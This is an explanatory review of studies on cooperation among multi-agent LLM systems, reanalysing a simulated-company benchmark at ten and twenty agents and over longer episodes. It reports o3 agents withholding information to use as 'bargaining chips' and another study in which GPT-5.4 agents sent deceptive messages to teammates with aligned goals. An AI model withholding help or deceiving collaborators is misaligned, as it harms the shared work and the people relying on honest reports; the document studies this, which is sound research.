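# Do more agents and longer episodes expose brittle cooperation in multi-agent LLM systems?

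## What is being scaled, and when is a cooperative strategy brittle?

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. An LLM agent is an LLM running in a loop with other software. The software describes a situation in words, the model replies with an action in a fixed format, and the software carries out the action and describes the new situation. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that share one environment, where the result for each depends on what the others do. Developers use such systems to split up software projects, for example, and social scientists use them to simulate how groups of people behave. Both uses require the agents to cooperate, and much recent research is about how well they do so.

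Most of that research uses small groups and short interactions. *AGENTSNET* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing multi-agent benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) cover two to five agents, while its own tests go up to 100. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) runs repeated games for as many as 500 rounds, and reports that most earlier studies of LLMs in such games stopped at ten or fewer. Small tests remain common. For example, *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) used teams of three and five agents in a fishing game of at most 12 rounds.

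Results at this size may not carry over to larger groups or longer episodes. Each added agent is one more that the others have to respond to, keep track of and rely on. Episode length may matter too. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that conflicts of interest can do the most damage when agents interact for long enough to adapt to each other's strategies. These are reasons to run larger and longer tests, but they do not by themselves show that cooperation breaks down in them.

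### Agents, rounds and episodes

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes an environment with the usual parts, in which ten agents work in an imaginary company. On its turn, each agent receives a prompt that lists its current tasks, the information it holds, a directory of which agents hold the rest, its messages, and its own past actions and private notes. The model replies with any number of actions, such as asking another agent for a figure or submitting a finished task.

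A round is one cycle in which every agent acts once. In this environment the agents act one after another in random order, but in many games they act at the same time, without seeing what the others have chosen. An episode is the whole sequence of rounds, here 20. Some episodes can stop early, as in the fishing game, which ends as soon as the resource collapses.

The scale of an episode depends on the agent count (N), which is the number of LLM agents that interact in it, and the episode length (T), which is the number of rounds. The baseline is the small configuration in which researchers first test a system, and scaling means raising N, T or both from there. A run is one complete episode. LLMs normally choose their words partly at random, so two runs of the same configuration can end differently. Experimenters therefore repeat runs to see how much of any difference in results is due to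 chance. Yadav and colleagues ran each configuration five times.

History length is the number of past rounds an agent can see when it decides, and it is easy to confuse with episode length. An agent in round 400 with a history length of 5 sees only rounds 395 to 399. In many set-ups the visible history grows with the episode, so a change in behaviour late in a long episode could come from either. Liu and colleagues set the two separately, with history lengths from 0 to 80.

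In most of these experiments, every agent is a copy of the same model. Increasing N therefore adds agents with the same habits, which tend to make the same errors.

### Three kinds of task

Cooperation means different things depending on what the agents have to do together. In the simplest case, they share work towards one goal, as in the simulated company studied by Yadav and colleagues. Each agent always has two tasks open, and each task needs four of the 100 pieces of information distributed among the agents. No agent gains by withholding information, because sending a piece costs nothing, the sender keeps its own copy, and the instructions tell every agent to maximise the revenue of the whole system.

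Such a group can still do badly through a cooperation failure, where an agent could help but does not, or a competence failure, where an agent fails to ask, track or finish work correctly, however willing it is to help. Either can lower output, so Yadav and colleagues separated them by automating one side of the exchange. When software answered every request truthfully, agents running on OpenAI's o3 model reached about 95% of the best achievable output, so they could ask for what they needed and submit it. When software made the requests and the o3 agents had to answer them, output was about 15%. The researchers observed the shortfall in sending but inferred that the agents withheld information on purpose. They support this inference with the agents' private notes, while granting that such notes may rationalise a choice rather than cause it.

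In a second kind of task, the agents must reach agreement. In the consensus task of Grötschla and colleagues, each agent exchanges messages only with its neighbours in a network, and after a fixed number of rounds each must announce 0 or 1. The group succeeds if all agents announce the same value, whether 0 or 1. Again, no agent has a reason to obstruct the others. The difficulty is getting all the agents to the same answer when each can communicate only with its neighbours.

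In a mixed-motive game, by contrast, each agent gains by defecting (serving itself at the group's expense), but all do better if all cooperate. The term often has a wider sense. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) applies it wherever the agents' objectives are neither identical nor completely opposed, and counts the depletion of a common natural resource among the cooperation failures that can result. A shared fishery fits both senses, and is simple enough to show what "brittle" means using arithmetic.

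### A worked example: the fish pool

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which agents share a pool of 100 fish. In each round the agents take their catch simultaneously, and the remaining fish then double, up to a limit of 100. The pool counts as dead once it falls below 5. If the pool holds *h* fish and the group takes *C*, the next round starts with 2(*h* − *C*) fish or 100, whichever is smaller. The pool does not shrink as long as 2(*h* − *C*) is at least *h*, so the group can take up to half the fish each round.

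If five agents each take 10 fish from a pool of 100, the remaining 50 double to 100, and this can repeat indefinitely. But each agent has an incentive to take an extra fish. If one takes 11, the next round starts with 98 fish, and the group must catch 48 instead of 50 to bring the pool back to 100. The defector gains one fish, while its share of the group's two-fish loss is 0.4 fish with five agents and would be only 0.1 with 20.

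A reference policy is a scripted strategy that runs under the same rules as the agents. Its output serves as the ceiling for judging how well a group has done. For the pool, a suitable script is "take half the pool divided by N". The share of ceiling is the group's output divided by the reference policy's output at the same N and T. The table gives the total catch of four groups through the first rounds, with the share of ceiling in brackets.

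| Group | Pool at the start of rounds 1, 2, 3, 4 | Catch if T = 3 | Catch if T = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 agents take 10 each | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 150 (100%) | 600 (100%) |
| 6 agents take 10 each | 100, 80, 40, 0 | 160 (107%) | 160 (27%) |
| 10 agents take 10 each | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 100 (67%) | 100 (17%) |
| 5 agents take 11 each | 100, 90, 70, 30 | 165 (110%) | 195 (33%) |

A strategy is brittle if it cooperates well in the baseline setting but loses a large share of the ceiling when N or T changes, even though another strategy would still work. "Take 10" is brittle in N. It is perfect for five agents, but six agents who follow it empty the pool in round 3, and ten empty it in round 1. "Take 11" is brittle in T. Five agents who follow it last three rounds, then start round 4 with only 30 fish and take them all. "Take half the pool divided by N" works under both changes, so the losses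 are due to the other two rules and not to the game.

The agents who take 11 would pass a three-round test and even rank above the sustainable group, since they catch 165 fish against 150. The share can exceed 100% because the script never overfishes, while a group that knows which round is last loses nothing by emptying the pool in that round. The best possible catch over three rounds is 200 fish, taken as 50, 50 and then 100. Measured against that maximum, the agents who take 11 still score higher, at 83% against 75% for the sustainable group. Piatti and colleagues use a similar published measure called efficiency, which is the total catch divided by 50 times T, capped at 100%. The agents who take 11 would also have a perfect efficiency score after three rounds. The only sign of the coming collapse is that the pool has shrunk from 100 fish to 30.

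The example also shows that a baseline test can establish little about a strategy. An experimenter who watches five agents take 10 fish each, round after round, cannot tell whether they follow "take 10" or "take half the pool divided by N", because both rules give the same catch when N = 5 and the pool is full. Telling them apart requires a different N or a smaller pool. LLM agents also may not follow a fixed rule at all, and may instead reason their way to a new number each round.

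Rules that ignore group size occur in practice. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran the pool with 5 to 100 agents who could not communicate, using several prompting methods. With two of these methods, agents tended to conclude that they should each catch half the pool, whatever the group size. Half is correct for a single fisher, but any two agents who act on it empty the pool in one round, so five agents are enough to reveal the mistake. "Take 10" is more dangerous because it looks faultless at the group size people usually test.

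The coping rule keeps a depleted pool alive but does not restore it. At 60 fish, for example, the group takes 30, the remaining 30 double, and the pool returns to 60. The rule also assumes that agents can catch fractions of a fish. In the version Yuan and colleagues ran, catches are whole numbers, and at N = 100 the fair share is half a fish. The pool then stays at its full level only if half the agents take one fish and half take none, so the agents must decide who goes without.

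### Other reasons for a fall

A group can do worse at a larger scale even if no strategy is brittle, for example because the resource is saturated. The pool yields at most 50 fish a round in the long run, however many agents there are, so going from five agents to ten cuts the catch per agent from 10 fish to 5, even with perfect cooperation. The share of ceiling stays at 100%, because the reference policy is subject to the same limit.

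The task may also have become harder. In the consensus task, information travels one step through the network per round, so agents that are farther apart need more rounds to learn about each other. Grötschla and colleagues therefore run 2D + 1 rounds, where D is the network's diameter, the number of steps between its two most distant agents. If they had kept the number of rounds fixed as the network grew, the most distant agents would eventually have been unable to exchange information. Failing the task for that reason would be little evidence about the agents, since a script relying on the same messages would also lack that information.

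Gradual decline is harder to distinguish from brittleness. Yuan and colleagues also ran a test in which the team takes a target only if all N agents choose it in the same step. If each agent independently picks the right target with probability *p*, the step succeeds with probability *p* to the power N. For *p* = 0.95, that is 90% with two agents, 77% with five and 36% with twenty. The success rate falls because more agents must all choose correctly, even though each is as reliable as before. Longer episodes have a similar effect. If every round carries a 1% risk that someone empties the pool by mistake, 89% of runs survive 12 rounds and 30% survive 120.

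The share of ceiling falls in these cases because a script that always takes the first target on the list never misses, and the loss becomes large over a long enough stretch. Read literally, the definition would then make almost any imperfect strategy brittle at some scale. It is more useful to distinguish strategies by whether their failure at scale can be predicted from the baseline. Given enough runs, a steady error rate can be measured at the baseline and used to estimate roughly how it will affect a larger group. But the catches of five agents who take 10 each give no indication of what a sixth will do.

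### Why raw totals mislead

The pool's maximum stays fixed as N grows, whereas in shared work the maximum usually rises because each new agent adds capacity. Totals for shared work are therefore hard to interpret until they are divided by the maximum possible. In Yadav and colleagues' simulated company, an agent needs one round to request information and can submit the finished task in the next. With two tasks open per agent, perfect play completes about N × 2 × T/2 tasks over T rounds (for an even T), or 200 for ten agents over 20 rounds. The researchers' scripted policy completed 204, slightly more than this estimate, because information spreads as agents share it. With twenty agents, the policy completed 400.

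Groups of ten agents running on o3 completed 34.4 tasks on average, and groups of twenty completed 73.4. Output more than doubled, but as a share of the ceiling it only went from 17% to 18%, so the larger group did about as poorly as the smaller one. The second figure is uncertain by plus or minus 17.9 tasks, which means the true share could be anywhere between about 14% and 23%. Episode length needs the same correction. The script completed 100 tasks in 10 rounds and 314 in 30, so a group has to roughly triple its output over the longer episode to keep the same share of the ceiling.

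A total that stays flat as the group grows is just as ambiguous. In the fish pool, 50 fish a round at every group size is perfect cooperation. In the company, DeepSeek-R1's total stayed at a little over 80 tasks when the number of agents rose from ten to twenty, while the ceiling nearly doubled. Yadav and colleagues call its cooperative strategy brittle.

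## Did cooperation collapse when ten agents became twenty?

Yadav and colleagues judge DeepSeek-R1 on one comparison, in which they doubled the group from ten agents to twenty and kept the episode at 20 rounds. DeepSeek-R1's output, as a share of the ceiling, fell by about half. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro had smaller losses, but the evidence for them is stronger. The other five models changed too little to distinguish from chance. The most striking evidence for a collapse is a fall in DeepSeek-R1's "pipeline efficiency" from 89.6% to 20.4%, but the two percentages measure different things. The cause of the real losses is unknown because the experiments that might separate unwilling agents from overloaded ones used only ten agents.

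### A company where helping is free

The study, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026, is about a kind of cooperation that ought to be easy. Each piece of information in the simulated company is a figure, such as a department's budget or a quarter's sales. In a group of ten, every agent starts with ten pieces that no other agent holds. The software randomly picks the four pieces for each task, and each finished task earns $10,000.

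At the start, an agent lacks on average 7.2 of the eight pieces its two tasks require. An agent that answers a request may send a false number, which halves what the recipient earns from the task and costs the sender nothing. Although the instructions put the whole system's revenue first, each prompt also includes a board of every agent's earnings so far.

The best policy under these rules needs no strategic skill. An agent asks every holder for each missing piece, sends whatever others ask for, and submits each task as soon as it is complete. The reference policy does this and completes 204 tasks, which is the upper limit for the groups of ten.

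The table shows how groups of ten performed, with 95% confidence intervals across the runs. The response rate is the number of truthful sends per 100 requests received, and it can exceed 100% because agents sometimes send pieces without being asked. Pipeline efficiency is the fraction of feasible tasks that the agents submit. A task becomes feasible once its owner holds all four pieces. The last two columns give the share of the ceiling in the automation test, in which software handled either the requests or the answers.

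| Model | Tasks completed | Share of ceiling | Response rate | Pipeline efficiency | Software requests | Software answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 161.0 ± 2.9 | 79% | 108% | 99.8% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 ± 9.6 | 65% | 88% | 89.7% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 102.8 ± 17.3 | 50% | 95% | 95.4% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 ± 8.7 | 46% | 52% | 89.6% | 70% | 75% |
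| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 ± 8.6 | 39% | 45% | 95.1% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 62.2 ± 7.3 | 30% | 66% | 67.9% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 34.4 ± 2.6 | 17% | 60% | 44.6% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 ± 1.6 | 6% | 77% | 11.0% | 30% | 14% |

A group can have high pipeline efficiency but low output. DeepSeek-R1's agents submitted about 90% of the tasks they were able to submit, but the group completed less than half of the tasks possible. Most of the shortfall therefore arose earlier, while agents were still missing pieces they needed.

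More capable models did not reliably do better. o3 is stronger than o3-mini on general tests but completed a third as many tasks. Yadav and colleagues compared each model's output with its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, and found a correlation of only 0.16. With only eight models, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The study therefore shows that capable models can cooperate badly, but not that capability makes no difference.

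*The Collaboration Gap* (2025) supports the weaker claim with a larger sample. It covers 32 models on maze puzzles and reports that models that solve mazes well alone do significantly worse when paired with an identical copy of themselves. So some of the loss from working together can appear with only two agents.

### Does automated requesting measure willingness?

Yadav and colleagues used the automation test to separate cooperation failures from competence failures. When software made the requests, it asked for every missing piece in every round. In both versions, the agents still had to submit their own tasks.

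Gemini-2.5-Flash reached 86% of the ceiling when software did the asking but only 26% when software did the answering, so its agents were willing to share but poor at asking. o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini showed the opposite pattern, and Yadav and colleagues conclude that these three models fail mainly at cooperation. Their plain-language summary for ICML contrasts models "unwilling to help" with models "simply unable to act competently".

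For o3-mini, this conclusion is doubtful. In ordinary runs, its agents answered 95% of the requests they received, which suggests they were willing to help. Yet output fell from 50% of the ceiling to 17% when software made the requests for them. This saved the agents one job but gave them more requests to handle. Multiplying average tasks by average messages per task gives roughly 450 messages per run in the ordinary version and 815 in the automated one. The test may therefore measure how well agents handle a large volume of messages as well as how willing they are to help.

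The submission figures support the same conclusion. With automated requests, o3-mini's agents submitted only 61% of the tasks that were ready, compared with 95% in ordinary runs. o3 submitted 43% of its ready tasks when software made the requests and all of them when software answered. Submitting a finished task earns money for the agent and the group, so even an agent unwilling to help others has no reason to hold back. The agents knew how to submit, but did so less reliably when they also had a stream of requests to answer.

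Automating the answers has the reverse effect, since the agents no longer have to handle requests from others. o3-mini's 92% in that version shows that its agents can ask and submit when they have little else to do, but not that they can do so while also handling requests from nine others.

Load cannot be the whole explanation, however, because GPT-4.1-mini, the weakest model in the study, improved from 6% to 30% when software made the requests, and both Gemini models and Claude Sonnet 4 also improved. Whatever went wrong for o3-mini was specific to certain models. The researchers write that agents "choose not to (or fail to)" send information, which allows for either unwillingness or inability. Varying the number of automated requests per turn could separate the two, because an unwilling agent should withhold information even when only one request arrives.

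### What the recorded thoughts add

Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of the agents' private notes, or "private thoughts", for set phrases. They counted a thought as "hard defection" if it mentioned withholding, leverage or putting the agent's own tasks first. They left out phrases such as "wait for response", which may be innocent. By this count, hard defection appeared in 39.3% of o3's thoughts, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's, 2.7% of DeepSeek-R1's, 0.1% of o3-mini's, and none of Gemini-2.5-Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's.

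o3's thoughts often treat the exchange as a negotiation. One agent planned to "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need." Another expected that a piece with the value 100 would make "a great bargaining chip". The number attached to a piece has no effect on what a task earns, so this agent may have mistaken it for a price.

The plan to "retain" a piece may also come from a misunderstanding. A sender always keeps its copy, but the instructions in the paper's appendix describe sending as a transfer without mentioning this. An agent that expected to lose the piece would have a reason to keep it until its own tasks were done, even if it was trying to help the group succeed. It could have learned otherwise after its first send, because the prompt would still list the piece among its information. o3's thoughts are good evidence that it bargained, but weaker evidence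 that it understood that bargaining was pointless.

A phrase search cannot distinguish an agent that plans to withhold information from one that sees no reason to withhold it. Yadav and colleagues describe the thoughts as reasoning that comes before the actions, but an agent that follows the prompt's response format lists its actions first and then writes thoughts to explain its strategy.

It is also unclear which runs the thoughts come from. The o3-mini runs in this analysis averaged 27.2 tasks instead of the 102.8 in the main results, and the DeepSeek-R1 runs averaged 156.4 instead of 93.5. The researchers do not explain the differences. The lower o3-mini figure makes the finding for that model more informative, because its agents used almost no language of defection even in runs where they reached only 13% of the ceiling. Something other than defection seems to have caused their low output.

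### Three attempts to raise output

Yadav and colleagues then tried to improve the groups of ten, first by telling the agents the best policy, which is to request everything needed, send what others request and submit as soon as possible. GPT-5-mini's output doubled to 156.8 tasks, and DeepSeek-R1's rose from 93.5 to 166.4, or 82% of the ceiling. o3 reached only 62.8 tasks.

The researchers regard these explicit instructions as a remedy for incompetence. But one of the instructions is to answer requests, so a gain may equally come from agents sharing more. GPT-5-mini benefited most, and the researchers identify its main problem as cooperation. Gemini-2.5-Flash, the clearest case of poor requesting, gained only 21%.

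Paying for help had its largest effect on o3. When agents received $1,000, a tenth of a task's value, for each piece they truthfully sent, o3's output nearly tripled to 100.0 tasks. This fits the idea that o3's agents could share but had no incentive to. But output was still half the ceiling, and the response rate rose only from 60% to 69%.

The last change hid the revenue board, the public system messages and each agent's own earlier thoughts. Output more than doubled for GPT-4.1-mini, though only to 25.2 tasks, and rose by 29% for o3-mini. The researchers suggest that comparison with other agents had made these models competitive or defensive. However, hiding text also shortens the prompt, which could help an overloaded agent without changing its attitude to others. Claude Sonnet 4's output fell by 15%, from 132.0 ± 9.6 tasks to 112.2 ± 21.9, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

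A few sentences of instruction raised DeepSeek-R1's ten-agent group from under half the ceiling to over four-fifths of it. This large effect raises the question of whether the same instructions would also have prevented the losses with twenty agents. Yadav and colleagues do not report results for that case, so the answer is unknown.

### The reported collapse at twenty agents

With twenty agents instead of ten and otherwise unchanged settings, seven of the eight models completed more tasks. DeepSeek-R1 completed fewer, dropping from 84.4 to 81.6. Yadav and colleagues describe the fall in its pipeline efficiency as a collapse, and conclude that its cooperative strategy is brittle and fails in a denser environment. They also report steep falls in efficiency for other models, such as from 95.4% to 46.8% for o3-mini and from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini-2.5-Pro. They infer from these falls that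 agents in larger groups struggle to process requests and submit completed tasks in time.

The efficiency figures do not support that inference, because the definition of efficiency changes between the two group sizes. For ten agents, efficiency is the fraction of feasible tasks that agents submitted, as defined earlier. For twenty agents, every figure equals the group's total tasks divided by 400, the approximate maximum for that size. Each twenty-agent response rate also equals the corresponding ten-agent rate multiplied by 0.85. Yadav and colleagues do not comment on either pattern, but both can be calculated from the published numbers.

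| Group | Efficiency, N = 10 (%) | Efficiency, N = 20 (%) | N = 20 tasks ÷ 400 (%) | Response rate, N = 10 (%) | N = 10 rate × 0.85 (%) | Response rate, N = 20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6 | 20.4 | 20.4 | 52.0 | 44.2 | 44.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89.7 | 50.9 | 50.9 | 87.7 | 74.545 | 74.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 99.8 | 73.2 | 73.15 | 108.1 | 91.885 | 91.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 95.1 | 30.3 | 30.35 | 45.4 | 38.59 | 38.6 |
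| o3-mini | 95.4 | 46.8 | 46.75 | 94.6 | 80.41 | 80.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 67.9 | 27.1 | 27.1 | 65.9 | 56.015 | 56.0 |
| o3 | 44.6 | 18.4 | 18.35 | 60.1 | 51.085 | 51.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.0 | 6.8 | 6.75 | 77.0 | 65.45 | 65.5 |
| Reference policy | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.05 | 100.0 | 85.0 | 85.0 |

The matching ten-agent figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 84.4 tasks divided by 200, or 42.2%. Yadav and colleagues report the same number for ten agents and 20 rounds in their results on episode length, again calling it pipeline efficiency. On a consistent measure, DeepSeek-R1 therefore fell from 42.2% with ten agents to 20.4% with twenty. Gemini-2.5-Pro fell from 80.5% to 73.2% and o3-mini from 51.4% to 46.8%. o3's efficiency, which had seemed to more than halve, rose slightly from 17.2% to 18.4%.

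A low figure at N = 20 thus means only that the group finished few tasks. The published figures do not show whether the agents submitted nearly every feasible task, as DeepSeek-R1's agents did in the smaller group, or very few of them.

The response rates are not usable either. With twenty agents, all eight models' rates fell to about 0.85 times their ten-agent values, and separate measurements would not normally all fall by the same proportion. The reference policy's rate also fell, from 100% to 85%, although it answers every request by design. The margins of error are unusual too. For the response rates, the twenty-agent margins are also about 0.85 times the ten-agent margins. For efficiency, the twenty-agent margin is 5.0 points for every model and for the reference policy, whose total varied by only 0.6 of a task. Until someone explains the factor of 0.85, these rates are not evidence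 that agents in larger groups helped each other less.

An explanation may lie in the code, which the researchers say they plan to release. Neither the ICML summary by Yadav and colleagues nor the page on their work at MATS, the research programme that supported them, includes these figures. The abstract on the MATS page covers only the results for ten agents.

### The losses that remain

These problems don't affect the totals, and dividing them by the reference policy's output, 204 and 400.2 tasks, gives a fair comparison. The table's final column combines the run-to-run uncertainty of both group sizes, treating them as independent.

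| Model | Tasks, N = 10 | Tasks, N = 20 | Share of ceiling, N = 10 | Share of ceiling, N = 20 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.4 ± 31.4 | 81.6 ± 36.0 | 41% | 20% | −21.0 ± 17.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 ± 9.6 | 203.6 ± 19.7 | 65% | 51% | −13.8 ± 6.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 161.0 ± 2.9 | 292.6 ± 10.0 | 79% | 73% | −5.8 ± 2.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.2 ± 33.7 | 121.4 ± 50.8 | 37% | 30% | −6.5 ± 20.8 |
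| o3-mini | 102.8 ± 17.3 | 187.0 ± 11.7 | 50% | 47% | −3.7 ± 9.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 62.2 ± 7.3 | 108.4 ± 6.2 | 30% | 27% | −3.4 ± 3.9 |
| o3 | 34.4 ± 2.6 | 73.4 ± 17.9 | 17% | 18% | +1.5 ± 4.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 ± 1.6 | 27.0 ± 4.4 | 6% | 7% | +1.0 ± 1.4 |

Only the top three rows show a fall larger than the uncertainty. The evidence is strongest for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, whose runs varied little. These two models did best in groups of ten, so cooperating well in a group of ten did not guarantee cooperating as well in a group of twenty. The models that did worst at N = 10, o3 and GPT-4.1-mini, had similarly low shares at N = 20.

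DeepSeek-R1's share fell by far the most, but its drop is also the hardest to measure. The true share could have been from 26% to 57% with ten agents and from 11% to 29% with twenty. These ranges overlap slightly. The estimated drop of 21 points only just exceeds its margin of error, and with eight models, one such result could occur by chance.

Other data suggest that the fall is real and perhaps larger. Yadav and colleagues give two ten-agent totals for DeepSeek-R1, 84.4 ± 31.4 tasks in the comparison with twenty agents and 93.5 ± 8.7 in their main results. With the second total, the drop would be about 25 points, with a margin of 10. Ten DeepSeek-R1 agents also did considerably better in shorter and longer episodes, and in the runs that supplied the private thoughts. The comparison may understate what ten agents can do. If so, the model lost more than half of its share when the group doubled.

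DeepSeek-R1 is probably brittle by the definition used here, since its share of the ceiling halved while the reference policy kept up with the ceiling. Each agent completed about 8.4 tasks in the group of ten and 4.1 in the group of twenty. Claude Sonnet 4 is a milder case, falling from 13.2 tasks per agent to 10.2. "Collapse" is too strong a word for the models as a whole, because five show no clear change and Gemini-2.5-Pro still reached almost three-quarters of the ceiling.

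### Why might twenty agents do worse?

Yadav and colleagues attribute the losses to "a more complex planning environment and a larger action space", meaning that each agent has more possible moves. Each agent does have more possible partners, 19 instead of 9, but the amount of help it needs barely changes. If the 100 pieces stayed fixed, as the unchanged settings imply, each agent in the larger group starts with five pieces instead of ten, and the expected number of missing pieces for its two tasks rises only from 7.2 to 7.6. If every agent asks for what it lacks, the number of incoming requests per agent rises by the same amount. An agent does need help from more of the others, on average 6.5 in the larger group compared with 5.2 in the smaller one.

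A constant rate of unanswered requests would not explain the losses either. Suppose an agent asks for every missing piece and has a 90% chance of receiving each one in time. At the start, with ten agents, each of the four pieces in a task is then available with a probability of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91, and all four are available 69% of the time. With twenty agents, the figures are 0.905 and 67%. That drop of about two points is much smaller than the 14 points Claude Sonnet 4 lost, so something about the agents' behaviour must have changed with the size of the group.

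A longer prompt is one possible explanation. The directory starts with 100 entries at either size but gains one whenever an agent receives a new piece, so it can grow about twice as fast with twenty agents. The revenue board has twice as many lines from the start, and the public channel carries announcements from twice as many agents. An agent could overlook a request or lose track of a task in the extra text, even though it has no more work to do than it would in a group of ten.

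The message counts give this idea some support. Messages per completed task rose from 3.5 to 5.9 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 3.1 to 4.3 for Gemini-2.5-Pro. Multiplying these by the number of completed tasks shows that each agent sent roughly a quarter to a third more messages per round while finishing fewer tasks. For DeepSeek-R1, the same calculation shows messages per agent falling by more than half, which doesn't fit the idea that agents were swamped. This estimate is very rough, because the ten-agent figure is 10.3 messages per task with a margin of 8.0, but it is a reason not to assume that one mechanism explains all three losses.

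Agents may also fail to seek out new partners. In *Multi-Agent LLMs Fail to Explore Each Other*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) report that LLM agents explore one another poorly and fall into "myopic and polarized interaction patterns". If DeepSeek-R1's agents settled on a few familiar partners, more of the pieces they needed would be held by other agents in a larger group. That would fit the drop in messages, but it is a conjecture, since Choi and colleagues did not study the simulated company.

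The automation test could narrow down these explanations, but Yadav and colleagues report it only for ten agents. The ten-agent results don't settle the question even for DeepSeek-R1, which reached 70% of the ceiling with automated requests and 75% with automated answers, because both its sharing and its requesting could still have worsened with twenty agents. The published results for twenty agents show how much output the groups lost, but not whether the agents asked less, shared less or failed to submit.

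### Newer models and neighbouring tests

All eight models date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones. No one appears to have published the same comparison between ten and twenty agents using newer models. Each loss was measured on a particular model, and a successor to DeepSeek-R1 may behave quite differently.

In related experiments, agents shared information well in some cases and badly in others. *AsymPuzl*, a puzzle for two agents who each see part of the information, has the same basic structure as the simulated company. Strong models such as GPT-5 reliably solved it by sharing everything they knew within two turns. Comparing this result with GPT-5-mini's 45% response rate among ten agents doesn't show that group size caused the difference, because GPT-5-mini is a smaller model and the company gives its agents a continuous stream of tasks instead of a single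 puzzle.

A newer model does not guarantee honest cooperation either. *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss* placed agents running on GPT-5.4 in a resource-gathering simulation where they could talk freely and no prompt mentioned deception. Even when the agents' goals were fully aligned, 28.65% of their messages were deceptive, compared with 21.65% among agents with competing goals. As in the company, agents failed to share information accurately even without a conflict of interest. But the study varied the agents' goals, not the size of the group, so it cannot show what a larger group would do.

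*SILO-BENCH* (2026) offers closer evidence on scale because it also splits information among agents who must combine it, and it tests much larger groups. Its agents communicated actively but often failed to turn what they exchanged into a correct result, and on the hardest tasks no group of more than 50 agents succeeded. This is more a failure of competence than a refusal to help. It makes the losses at twenty agents in the simulated company more plausible, although a success rate of zero could also mean that the tasks became harder as the groups grew.

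## Do longer episodes break cooperation?

Longer episodes do not generally break cooperation. In the simulated company, tripling the number of rounds clearly hurt three of the eight models and helped one. In games of 500 rounds, cooperation often decayed, but mainly when agents could see a long record of earlier rounds. The risk seems to come less from the number of rounds than from a group's inability to recover after something goes wrong.

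### Ten, twenty and thirty rounds

Yadav and colleagues ran groups of ten agents for 10, 20 and 30 rounds, with the other settings unchanged. The reference policy completed 100, 204 and 314 tasks, respectively. The table gives each model's output as a share of those ceilings. The last column combines the run-to-run uncertainty of the shortest and longest episodes.

| Model | 10 rounds | 20 rounds | 30 rounds | Change from 10 to 30, in points |
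|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 77% | 79% | 83% | +6.7 ± 3.1 |
| o3 | 15% | 17% | 25% | +10.3 ± 13.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66% | 65% | 61% | −5.4 ± 7.2 |
| o3-mini | 55% | 50% | 49% | −5.6 ± 5.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76% | 41% | 68% | −7.1 ± 8.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10% | 6% | 4% | −6.4 ± 3.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 36% | 30% | 25% | −11.3 ± 8.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 66% | 37% | 39% | −26.8 ± 12.6 |

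The declines for GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-4.1-mini are larger than chance would easily explain, and Gemini-2.5-Pro gained. o3-mini's decline only just exceeds its margin of error, and the changes for o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 are within theirs.

The clearest case of brittleness in T is GPT-5-mini. In ten rounds it completed about as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 (65.8 against 66.0), but in 30 rounds it completed only 122.6 against 190.2. Yadav and colleagues count the rise from 65.8 to 122.6 as a gain, although the ceiling more than tripled over the same range. The whole loss had already appeared at 20 rounds, as the separate main result for that length (39% of the ceiling) confirms.

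DeepSeek-R1's results are harder to interpret. Yadav and colleagues write that its share of the ceiling "remains stable across horizons", which roughly fits the shortest and longest episodes but not the dip to 41% between them. DeepSeek-R1 completed about 131 more tasks in 30 rounds than in 20, while the reference policy completed only 110 more. A group that was struggling at round 20 would be unlikely to outpace the reference policy over the next ten rounds, so the 20-round runs were probably unusually poor.

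The researchers suggest that extra rounds helped o3 agents overcome early miscoordination, citing a fall in messages per task from 44.1 to 19.1. But the first figure has a margin of 42.2, so the fall may be due to chance. The mechanism is still plausible, because agents keep every piece they receive and so should need fewer requests in later tasks. Gemini-2.5-Pro's results fit this explanation better than o3's, since its messages per task fell from 3.3 to 2.4 as its share of the ceiling rose.

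The published response rates also fall as episodes lengthen, for example from 88% to 72% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 100% to 87% for Gemini-2.5-Pro. The rate can fall without agents becoming less willing to help, since the reference policy answers every request and its rate still fell from 100% to 96.5%. One possible reason is that as pieces spread to more agents, an agent that asks every holder of a piece sends more requests, and the software ignores duplicate deliveries. Gemini-2.5-Pro came closer to the ceiling even as its response rate fell.

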